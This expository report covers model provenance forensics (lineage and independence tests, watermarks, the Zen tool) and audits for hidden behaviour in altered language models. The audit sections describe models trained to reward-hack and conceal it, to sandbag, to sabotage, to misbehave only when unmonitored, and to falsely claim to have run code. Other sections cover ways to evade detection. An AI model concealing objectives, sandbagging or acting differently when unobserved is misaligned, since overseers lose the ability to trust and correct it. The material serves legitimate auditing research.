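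Heavy training can hide a model's parent from black-box tests even if nobody intends it to. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test based on how often a model gives each possible one-token answer. NVIDIA openly derived one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but in this test the model was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. An investigator relying on this result would have missed the real parent and might have wrongly accused NVIDIA of copying Qwen.

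### Testing whether two models started independently

Huawei claimed to have trained Pangu from scratch. An investigator who has both models' weights can test a claim like this more directly, and without collecting unrelated models for comparison, by using the methods in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025).

The test relies on the order of the units inside an MLP having no effect on the model's outputs. If a developer swaps unit 3 and unit 7, together with all the weights leading into and out of them, the outputs stay exactly the same. Training from scratch begins with random weights, so chance determines which unit ends up in position 3. If two models were trained independently, unit 3 in one should therefore be no more similar to unit 3 in the other than to the other's unit 7. If one model was made from the other, its units will usually still be in the same positions.

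The investigator measures how well the two models' units match in their original positions, then shuffles one model's units and measures again, repeating this perhaps 999 times. If the models are independent, every order of the units was equally likely, so the original order has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching better than all 999 shuffled versions. The shuffled versions serve the same purpose as the control models in the black-box test. Similar training data can't cause a false alarm, because it gives no reason for similar units to end up in the same positions.

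This guarantee holds only if the initial weights are equally likely in any order and the training procedure doesn't treat units differently according to their position. Zhu and colleagues think common training methods satisfy this. They applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that wasn't independent.

A thief can easily evade the basic test by shuffling the units of a stolen model, which doesn't affect its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another version that first matches up the two models' units. It tolerates shuffling and some changes of architecture, so it would suit a suspected case of upcycling better, but it no longer has an exact error rate.

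A rejection of independence shows that two models share starting weights, but not which came first or whether both came from a third model. In the Pangu dispute the dates would help, since Huawei released Pangu months after Alibaba had published Qwen 2.5. A finding of independence wouldn't rule out every kind of copying either. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that no comparison of weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers.

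A model can also have several parents. Developers often merge models by taking a weighted average of their weights, so that each weight in the result is

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, where the proportions αᵢ add up to 1

Here xᵢ is the corresponding weight in parent i. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes a list of possible parents and estimates the proportions from a sample of about half a million weights per type of matrix. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. An investigator could use it to tell a licence holder how much of a merged model came from the holder's work, provided the real parents were on the list.

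### Marks that owners plant in advance

*KinGuard* (2026) describes how owners can watermark a model by training it further on a special set of texts. To check a suspect model later, the owner gives it the first half of each text and measures whether it continues these texts more faithfully than others. Older methods train the model to give a fixed response to a secret trigger. Both kinds of watermark work only if the owner adds them before releasing the model.

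Forgery is the main weakness of watermarks as evidence of ownership. A thief can plant a second watermark in the stolen copy, so that both the thief and the owner can demonstrate one. Someone could also search any published model for inputs that happen to produce odd responses, then claim to have planted them. Yoon and colleagues mention that an attacker could also imitate the watermark in a provider's outputs to frame the provider.

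An owner can guard against some of this by depositing a hash of the secret mark with a third party before releasing the model. The deposit proves the mark existed by that date, and a rival who invented a mark later would have no such record. But it doesn't show who put the mark into the suspect model, because anyone who fine-tunes a marked model, with or without a licence, will probably pass the mark on.

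### Composer 2 and the limits of lineage

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming its base model. A user noticed a model identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson of Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open base, and said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake.

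People had also asked whether Cursor was breaking Kimi's licence, which requires large commercial products to display the model's name. Moonshot's Kimi account replied by congratulating Cursor and saying that Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Because Cursor had admitted that its model was derived from Kimi and Moonshot had confirmed the permission, neither company needed a statistical test, and no such test could have revealed the partnership.

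Without statements like these, an outsider could easily have mistaken a licensed model for a stolen one. *One Token Is Enough* reports a similar anomaly in Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own in-house model. Its distance from an open Qwen model was 0.141, almost exactly the median of 0.140 for two samples of the same model. The paper presents this as a statistical finding about what the service returned. It makes no claim about intent and allows for innocent explanations. If Writer was serving a Qwen model, that model's licence may have allowed it, and the remaining complaint would be about how Writer marketed it.

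Alibaba published Qwen 2.5 14B under the same Apache 2.0 licence as GPT-J, so Huawei was free to build on it if it kept the required notices. Proof that Pangu descends from Qwen would therefore not establish theft. It might show that Huawei left out a notice, and it would contradict Huawei's statement that it trained the model from scratch.

It also wouldn't identify who made that decision. One engineer could have loaded Qwen's weights without telling colleagues, or managers could have approved it. The people who wrote the denial might have known, or might have relied on what the team told them. The weights would be the same in all these cases, so an investigator would need the training logs, the early saved versions of the model and the team's messages. Huawei presumably has these records, and the early versions could also clear it. If Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, the first saved weights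 should be close to random and unlike Qwen's.

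## Zen: rebuilding a customised model whose source code is missing

Huawei had published Pangu's weights, but a company that builds a private model into a car or a drone publishes nothing and may encrypt the copy on the device. An investigator who seizes the device while it is running can still copy its memory, where the model normally has to be unencrypted to work. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, AiP, that recovers a model's weights from the copied memory. AiP worked on all 30 models tested, and each recovered model was exactly as accurate as it had been on the original machine.

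Those models used standard layers, whose code comes with the major software frameworks. Companies often add their own layers, and the weights are then useless without the code for those layers. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) presents a tool called Zen that recovers this code as well. Zen also identifies the open-source model the company started from, which gives the investigator a working program to put the recovered parts into.

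### A drone with an unfamiliar layer

In the paper's main example, an investigator has to check a drone's vision model for backdoors and other weaknesses before the drone goes into wide use. Tang, Zhang and Fang (2023) designed the model, HIC-YOLOv5, to find small objects in aerial photographs. They modified YOLOv5, a popular open-source program that draws boxes around objects, in three ways. They added an output stage that works on a finer grid, so the model is less likely to miss a pedestrian only a few pixels wide. They also added an attention block, which emphasises the most informative parts of the image, and a layer called involution.

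An ordinary convolution layer slides the same small filter across the whole image, whereas an involution layer uses a different filter at each position. An investigator who has a layer's weights but not its code doesn't know how to use them in a calculation. AiP recovered 9.3 million weights and 34 layers from the drone, but no code for the custom layers. Converting the model to ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, doesn't solve this, because ONNX also needs a definition of every non-standard layer. Looking for the code by hand would mean searching through the 59,054 functions in the drone's memory.

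Rebuilding a model so that it runs in the laboratory is worth the effort because investigators can then use tests that need access to the weights. In a simulated investigation of a self-driving car in 2024, Oygenblik and colleagues used such a test, and it flagged the right class of road sign in every poisoned model. A black-box test missed all of them and took far longer.

### From a memory image to a fingerprint

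Oygenblik and colleagues define a model as

M = (MR, PR, φ, E)

MR, the mathematical representation, consists of the weights, the layer types and the connections between layers. PR, the programmatic representation, is the code that performs the layers' calculations, and φ links each layer to its code. E, the execution context, is the hardware, software libraries and running state that the model depends on. MR, PR and φ together form the "unified representation", or fingerprint.

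Zen obtains the mathematical part with existing methods such as AiP's. To find the code, it uses the "code objects" that Python keeps in memory. Each code object holds a function's bytecode, the interpreter instructions that Python translates from the programmer's source code, along with details such as variable names. Zen lists all the code objects and keeps those that refer to the model's layer types, plus any functions they call. For the drone, this reduced the 59,054 functions to 342. Zen could then link the involution layer to a class (a bundle of related functions) named Involution, which contained the code for setting up and running the layer.

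The execution context is harder to recover because some libraries and settings may not be in memory. Zen approximates it with the base model's execution context, so it has to identify the base model before it can rebuild anything.

### Finding the base model

Zen compares the fingerprint with a library of fingerprints from known open-source models. It first discards every library model that doesn't share at least one function with identical bytecode. It then gives each remaining candidate two scores between 0 and 1.

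The mathematical score depends most on how the layers are connected, and less on the types of layer and the number and shape of their weights. It does not use the weights' values. For the programmatic score, Zen matches the functions of one model to those of the other. It shortlists the likeliest matches for each function by details such as variable names and the number of arguments, then decompiles the bytecode into approximate source code and measures how similar the texts are.

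Against YOLOv5, the drone's model scored 0.82 for mathematics and 0.98 for code, with a combined score of 0.94. The paper doesn't state how Zen weights the two, but nearly all the published scores fit this formula:

combined score ≈ 0.25 × mathematical score + 0.75 × programmatic score

For the drone, that is 0.205 + 0.735 = 0.94. Its average score against the six wrong base models was only 0.15.

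### Moving the customisations into a working program

The paired functions also show what the company changed. The company edited any function in the drone's model that differs from its partner in the base model, and added any that has no partner. Zen ignores functions that exist only in the base model, since the drone doesn't use them. It found three edited functions, eight added functions and nine added classes.

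The investigator downloads YOLOv5 and starts it. Zen overwrites the bytecode of the three edited functions in the running program, inserts the added code, and corrects the references between functions so that each one calls the right code. Once the recovered weights are loaded, the program is a working copy of the drone's model. Decompiled source code tends to be full of errors, so Zen transfers the bytecode and uses the decompiled text only to compare functions and show the investigator what changed.

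The rebuilt model scored 0.413 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, matching the original's score on the same data. Oygenblik and colleagues then tried a white-box attack, which uses a model's inner workings to calculate small, misleading changes to an image. The attack succeeded 82.3% of the time, which shows that white-box tools work on the rebuilt model. Ordinary image models are vulnerable to this attack too, so its success isn't evidence of tampering. Searching for a planted backdoor requires other tests, which researchers have tried in audit experiments.

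Even when the scores match, a fault in the drone's own code for preparing images could go unnoticed, because a copy that used YOLOv5's code for this step might work perfectly in the laboratory.

### What the 100% and 83% figures measure

Georgia Tech, where most of the researchers work, announced that Zen had achieved "100% attribution accuracy" on 21 models, even when they differed from their originals by more than 83%. Both figures need explanation.

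Seven of the 21 were unmodified base models that were already in Zen's library, so matching them was easy. The real test was the 14 customised models, two for each base:

| Base model | Customised model | Main change | Functions edited or added | Mathematical score | Programmatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv5-KD | Trained to imitate another detector | 15 of 341 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
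| YOLOv5 | HIC-YOLOv5 | Extra output stage, involution, attention | 11 of 342 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv7-C3 | Different convolution layers | 40 of 388 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv7-GAM | Attention added | 40 of 388 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| YOLOv8 | YOLOv8-Gold | New way of combining image features | 281 of 750 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| YOLOv8 | YOLOv8-SPD | New layers for small objects | 406 of 715 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
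| ResNet | ResNet-Ghost | Cheaper building blocks | 5 of 10 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| ResNet | ResNet-SE | Attention to selected channels | 5 of 8 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV2-Ghost | Cheaper building blocks | 11 of 39 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV3 | Successor design | 15 of 18 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 | Llama-PT | Code rewritten in another style | 12 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successor model | 20 of 27 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
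| nanoGPT | nanoGPT-LoRA | Low-rank additions | 16 of 29 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| nanoGPT | nanoGPT-RWKV | Attention replaced | 6 of 20 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Zen gave the right base model the highest combined score in all 14 cases. This is a good result, but the sample is small and isn't a random selection of customised models. Even if it were, zero errors in 14 cases would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 19%, at the 95% confidence level.

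The 83% figure comes from a single model, MobileNetV3, where Zen edited or added 15 of 18 functions. It measures how much of the model's code changed. The model's behaviour could stay almost the same despite that many code changes, or change greatly without any. YOLOv8-SPD has far more changed functions than MobileNetV3 but a lower percentage, because its code is much longer. The paper's percentages also don't always match its own counts. For Llama-PT, it gives 25%, although its counts, 12 of 20, make 60%.

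Judging by the scores, attribution seems to have depended almost entirely on the code. The programmatic score alone would have ranked the right base first every time, whereas the mathematical score alone would have matched YOLOv8-SPD to YOLOv5 and nanoGPT-LoRA to ResNet, an image classifier.

Zen therefore uses "base model" in an unusual sense. It counts Llama 2 as the base of Llama 3 because their code and architecture are so similar, even though Meta trained Llama 3 from scratch and not from Llama 2's weights. In the Pangu dispute, Zen might have shown that Huawei used Qwen's code, but statistical lineage tests would be needed to determine whether the weights came from Qwen.

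The evidence that the rebuilt models work is strongest for the image models, which were equally accurate before and after recovery. By contrast, among the 14 customised models, only an ONNX conversion of YOLOv5-KD worked. The error of the two nanoGPT variants differed from that of the originals by 0.01 because the researchers had resumed training. For the Llama models, "100%" means only that the researchers judged the output reasonable on 100 text samples. Directly comparing the outputs of the original and rebuilt models would have been a stricter test.

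### When the base model is missing or only the weights changed

The library contained the base of every customised model in the evaluation. Zen names the highest-scoring candidate, and the paper reports no minimum score and no test with the true base left out of the library. If a company had started from another company's private model, Zen might name a related public model instead, a weakness it shares with closed-list stylometry.

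A minimum score might help. With the formula above, no wrong base in the published results scores more than about 0.35, and the lowest published score for a correct one is 0.44. A threshold of 0.4 would have separated them, but it would need testing on models that weren't used to choose it. An investigator can add a suspected base model to the library, but only by running it and capturing its memory. For a private model, that requires the owner's cooperation or another seizure.

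Zen also can't detect a modification that changes only the values of the weights. If its library contained GPT-J, Zen should match PoisonGPT to that model perfectly and report no customisations, because Huynh and Hardouin changed neither the code nor the architecture. The same would apply if somebody at the hospital retrained the surgery classifier on false labels. Zen would still be useful, since it recovers the weights, which can then be compared with a known-good version.

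### Getting the memory image

The researchers ran every model on their own machine and captured its memory while the model was working. A crashed drone may have no power when an investigator finds it, which leaves no memory to copy. Zen also assumes that nobody has tampered with the memory image and that the device has no hardware protection against copying, such as memory encryption. Oygenblik and colleagues acknowledged that secure enclaves, protected areas of memory that some companies use for their models, pose the same problem.

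The timing of the memory image also matters if the model keeps learning after deployment, because an investigator who has only an early image will miss later tampering. In one of the 2024 experiments, the researchers took an image every five minutes during training and began adding poisoned data partway through. The hidden trigger worked less than 1% of the time in the last image before the poisoning and about 98% of the time in the next one, while the model's overall accuracy stayed at about 95%.

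### Deliberate disguise

Oygenblik and colleagues argue that renaming layers or adding dummy code would not defeat Zen, because the model still has to call the framework's standard operations. This is plausible for recovering the code, but they didn't test any deliberately disguised models. Attribution looks easier to defeat, because variable names affect how Zen compares functions, and its first filter requires at least one function to match exactly. An automatic tool that made a harmless change to every function might cause Zen to rule out the true base model. A different version of Python might have the same effect by accident, since it can compile the same source code to different bytecode.

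Someone could also load a second model as a decoy. The researchers consider this unrealistic because large models already fill most of a system's memory. But YOLOv5 has only 7.2 million weights, which take up about 29 megabytes at four bytes each, so a decoy of that size would fit easily even in a drone's memory. Zen should recover both models, and the investigator would then have to work out which one the drone was using.

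The simplest way to avoid the current version of Zen is to run the model without Python. Many devices run their models in compiled C++ programs, often just for speed. Oygenblik and colleagues think the approach could extend to these programs, but they haven't built that version.

### Identifying a base model and identifying a person

Oygenblik and colleagues use "attribution" to mean identifying the base model. The drone's base model is YOLOv5, which anyone can download, so identifying it gives almost no evidence of who customised the model. The recovered Involution class might lead an investigator to Tang and colleagues, but they only published the design, and any developer who had read their paper could have put it into the drone.

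Zen gives an investigator more to work with than a file of weights. The recovered functions are code, so stylometry could in principle compare them with a suspect's other programs. Bytecode keeps variable names, though not comments or layout. A code object also records the name of its source file, sometimes with a folder path that includes a username. But the drone has only 11 edited or added functions, and if its developer copied them from a public repository, they would reflect someone else's style.

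Zen can't establish authorisation either. Oygenblik and colleagues imagine that Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv8, suspects another company of using its code without a suitable licence. For the suspect model, they used YOLOv10, Tsinghua University's legitimate extension of YOLOv8. Zen matched it to YOLOv8 with a programmatic score of 0.92 and found modules that still had "ultralytics" in their names. Ultralytics could use such findings in court to show how much of its code the other company had reused. A licensed customer's model would produce the same findings, so the court would also need to see the licence.

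## Audit experiments: finding what a hidden modification does to behaviour

Zen can give an investigator a running copy of the drone's model and a list of the functions somebody changed, but it doesn't show how the model's behaviour differs as a result. To find out, the investigator has to run the model on test inputs, and the result depends heavily on which inputs they pick. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how well this works by secretly altering language models and asking other people, or automated agents, to discover what the alteration does.

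### Measuring a change in behaviour

A language model assigns a probability to every output it could give to a prompt. A modification changes these probabilities, so measuring its effect means comparing two distributions, P from the old model and Q from the new one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt x it is

KL(P‖Q | x) = Σ P(y|x) × ln[P(y|x) / Q(y|x)], summed over all outputs y

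In words, the investigator takes the logarithm of the ratio between an output's old and new probability, weights it by the old probability, and adds up the results for all outputs. The total is zero if the two models behave identically on x. The behavioural change over a test set is the average over its n prompts:

change = (1/n) × Σ KL(P‖Q | xᵢ)

Suppose a model names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon with a probability of 98% and Yuri Gagarin with 1%, and a modification swaps the two figures. The divergence on that question is 4.45. Over ten prompts about the moon landing, all equally affected, the average is also 4.45. If those ten belong to a set of 10,000 prompts and the rest are unaffected, the average is about 0.004. A light fine-tuning that shifted every answer by 0.02 would look like a much bigger change.

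A test that only counts correct answers also hides the modification. If the modification affects ten of 10,000 prompts, getting all ten wrong lowers the model's overall score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The order of the two models matters too. Suppose the old model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million times and the new one gives it once in a hundred. The divergence is only 0.01 with the old model first, as in the formula, because answers that the old model hardly ever gave receive hardly any weight. It is 0.08 with the new model first. An investigator looking for new behaviour should probably calculate both.

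With black-box access, an investigator usually can't see the model's probabilities and can only collect answers and count how many show a particular behaviour. This takes thousands of answers, so another language model usually grades them, which adds its own error. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had two models grade the same 100 answers and found only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

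The measured effect of a modification can depend heavily on the prompts used to test it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code, then tested it on unrelated questions. On eight questions they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the same modification produced misaligned answers 6% of the time.

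### When the earlier version is missing

These comparisons need the old model. If an investigator doesn't have it but the maker published test results, the investigator can rerun the same tests under the same settings and look for differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations miss unexpected differences because they only cover what somebody thought to test.

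A specification records how the makers intended the model to behave, which is closer to what Edwards and colleagues wanted to know. But a model may have violated its specification ever since its release, so a violation alone doesn't show that anyone changed it.

A suspect model can also be compared with a sibling, meaning a different model made from the same base. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each of their models twice, once on insecure code and once on secure code, and took the difference between the two versions' scores as the effect of the insecure code. They used this comparison because any fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make a model behave somewhat worse. Comparing a suspect model directly with its base would count that decline as part of the suspicious data's effect. At the hospital, a sibling might be a version of the classifier that the supplier adapted for another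 hospital, though some of the differences would then reflect the other hospital's patients.

An investigator who has two models to compare can look for differences automatically, without guessing in advance where they are. Kempf and colleagues compared methods for doing this. Some use a language model to describe the differences in words, and others search the models' internal activity. An improved version of the simpler, language-model approach performed about as well as the one that used internal activity.

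### Blind audits by people

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a blind audit of a model with a hidden objective. They had trained the model to pursue reward hacking, meaning getting high marks from its training process in ways the designers didn't intend, and then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

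That is encouraging, but an investigator also needs to know how often auditors wrongly flag a harmless model. The Anthropic audit included no harmless models designed to attract false positives. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. It trained two to sandbag, meaning to perform worse than they could on certain tests, and left the abilities of the other three intact. A second team, which had to identify the sandbagging models, classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. In a second round, in which it could also train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

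Anthropic had better results with an easier task. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three models that had learned to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and two harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Two harmless models are too few to give a good estimate of the false-positive rate, because an auditor who flagged three-quarters of all harmless models would still clear both about 6% of the time.

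All these numbers are too small to give an error rate that would satisfy a court, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge about their own game. Human audits are also hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't take part again. Automated agents don't have this problem, and Anthropic had already begun to use them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

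### AuditBench: 56 altered models

Sheshadri and colleagues used such agents to compare auditing tools on a much larger scale. They made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. One version slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

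The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described evaluators observing the behaviour in a model with the same name. They then trained all the models, by a milder or a stricter method, not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It questioned the suspect model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent examined every model 16 times with each tool.

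| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool needs | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat, including a system prompt | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of earlier automated test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent writing each input | Control over the raw text the model receives | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with automatically varied inputs | The same | 51.6% |
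| User sampling with automatically varied inputs | The same | 53.2% |
| Text completion with automatically varied inputs | The same | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | Internal activity | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in text completion it continues a piece of text outside any conversation. These tools help because a model trained not to disclose what it learned when acting as an assistant may still reveal it outside that role. For example, under user sampling, the model that favoured Anthropic invented users who said they worked there, which prompted the agent to check how the model treated Anthropic employees. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. It rarely did so without the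 tool.

The researchers count all three as black-box tools, but a company's chat service may not offer them, so an outsider could be limited to the 35.5% in the first row.

The way a model had been altered affected the success rate even more than the choice of tool. Success averaged 51.3% across the tools for models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, but only 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and received the stricter training. For the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. In a real case, an investigator usually won't know how the modification was made, and so can't tell which of these rates applies.

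Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. Honesty steering, which adds a pattern to that activity meant to make the model's answers more honest, hindered the audits. The steered models often confessed to misconduct they had not learned, and the auditing agent wasted time on these false leads. An investigator should therefore treat a model's confession with caution, especially one obtained by manipulating its internals.

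A later version of the same idea worked much better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% on the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool and 42% to 44% without steering. So a poor result for a tool may only mean that nobody has built a good version of it yet. These results cover only the document-trained models, which are the easier half of AuditBench.

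Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and still missed the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests checked for. A tool that labels patterns in the model's internal activity pointed clearly to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Confirming a suspicion is much easier than coming up with the right one. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of their tools.

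The success rates are generous in that they allow ten guesses, while an investigator might have to name a single modification in a report. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would wrongly report one in an unaltered model. The models also had quirks inherited from Llama that an agent could mistake for the planted behaviour.

Researchers are also trying to make altered models describe their own changes. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) proposes fine-tuning many copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then training a single LoRA adapter that makes every copy state what it has learned. The same adapter is then meant to work on a model whose behaviour is unknown, though that model would have to come from the same base as the copies.

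### Traces in a model's internal activity

An investigator who has both the suspect model and its predecessor can compare their activations, the numbers each layer calculates for a given input. Unlike subtracting the weights, which exposed PoisonGPT's edit, this comparison shows what the changed weights do when the model processes a text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that it can reveal the subject of a model's fine-tuning even when the texts are unrelated to that subject.

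They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and looked only at the first five tokens of each. For every one of these positions j, they subtracted the old model's activations in the middle layer from the new model's and averaged the differences:

δⱼ = average of (h_new,ⱼ − h_old,ⱼ)

Averaging over thousands of unrelated texts should cancel out whatever is specific to any one text and leave a constant bias that the fine-tuning added across all of them.

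Minder and colleagues put this bias into words in two ways. First, they used the model itself to find the tokens closest in meaning to δ. For a model that had learned to give risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Second, they added an amplified δ to the model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial model began to write about tripling the risk and doubling your return.

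An agent based on GPT-5 then received these results and had to say what each model had learned. The researchers tried this on 33 models fine-tuned from seven base models with one to 32 billion weights. A grade of 2 out of 5 meant, roughly, that the agent had recognised the general subject, and 4 or more meant that it had found specific details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
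|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and five questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Each question went to both models, so even the agent in the last row could compare their answers. It still did far worse than the agent that saw the activation differences and asked no questions.

AuditBench seems to contradict this, because its tools that read a model's internals did worse than its best black-box tools. The two studies used different models and agents, so they aren't directly comparable. But the results probably differ partly because AuditBench's internal tools examined only the suspect model, without comparing it with its predecessor. If so, an earlier version of the model helps an investigator more than access to the suspect model's internals alone.

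The earlier version doesn't have to be the one immediately before the modification. Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison for models with planted false facts, but subtracted the activations of the base model instead of those of the chat model before the facts were planted. The difference then also included the effects of all the chat training, yet the agent did about as well as before.

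The researchers themselves raise the main objection to these results, which is that they fine-tuned their models on very uniform data, such as thousands of documents about the same false facts. A model can fit such data better by developing a constant bias towards the subject, and the method detects that bias. The bias looks like a form of overfitting, because when the researchers removed it, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and two of the three models tested did better on other text.

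The traces largely disappear when the fine-tuning data are more varied. Adding one unrelated text for every ten in the fine-tuning data weakened them considerably. When there were as many unrelated texts as fine-tuning texts, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. Ordinary chat training left hardly any trace. A developer who adapts a model normally, with mixed data and several aims, may therefore produce a modification that this method can't identify, even without trying to hide it. The 91% is best understood as the success rate for one kind of change that is unusually easy to identify.

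The method would probably also fail on PoisonGPT, for a different reason. PoisonGPT's edit was designed to leave the model's responses to most inputs unchanged, so an average over ordinary texts should show almost no trace of it.

### Testing a suspicion by further training

Another group looks for hidden behaviour by teaching it. A model that already has a tendency should learn to show it openly with less training than a model that doesn't, much as a lapsed pianist relearns a piece faster than a beginner learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this into a test. They fine-tune the suspect model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small, random share of the trainable weights. They then calculate

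recovered share = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after full training

and compare the result with that of a control. The restriction is essential. If the training can change all the weights, every model learns the behaviour and the difference vanishes, whereas with too few weights none of them learns anything.

Researchers trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers when given such a prompt. Each model had a control that behaved well with or without such a prompt. Ten standard attacks, including prefilling, elicited the misbehaviour no more often from the altered models than from the controls. Limited training distinguished the altered model from its control in all five pairs, even though the training examples didn't include the condition that triggered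 the misbehaviour.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search through a huge number of prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. Those two behaviours served as the controls, so the test didn't need an earlier version of the model or a sibling model.

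However, an investigator would need to know what to look for, because the training examples must show the suspected behaviour or something close to it. The researchers tested the method on seven AuditBench models using related but not identical behaviours, after screening out models that didn't clearly show the behaviour they were supposed to have. They didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also changes the model under examination, so an investigator should use it only on a copy.

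### Why bad behaviour doesn't prove bad intent

An audit showing that a modified model now tells people to harm themselves does not prove that whoever modified it wanted this. The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues is the best evidence for this point.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the original experiment on emergent misalignment. That experiment fine-tuned a model on programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, although none of this behaviour was in the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

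Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The researchers suggested that the stated reason mattered because it offers an explanation for the insecure code other than malice by the assistant. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained with the legitimate reason still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the same code without it.

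A company that fine-tunes a model on code from careless programmers, without checking it for security flaws, could end up with a model that praises Nazis, although nobody at the company wanted that and no sentence in the data suggests it. A saboteur who chose the same data to spread vulnerable software could end up with the same model. An investigator who already knows what the training data was can't use the praise for Nazis to tell which of the two happened, because it was equally likely in both cases.

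The misbehaviour may originate in text that neither of them chose. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal patterns that strengthen during this kind of fine-tuning and can cause the misbehaviour. They then searched a million web pages from a collection used to train base models for text that activates these patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Their results support the view that fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned from human writing.

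Chance also affects the result. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 12 open models, training each one twice with different random starting conditions. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became broadly misaligned both times. Three others did so in only one run, even though the data and settings were the same. The result of a single run is therefore poor evidence of whether the person who trained the model meant harm.

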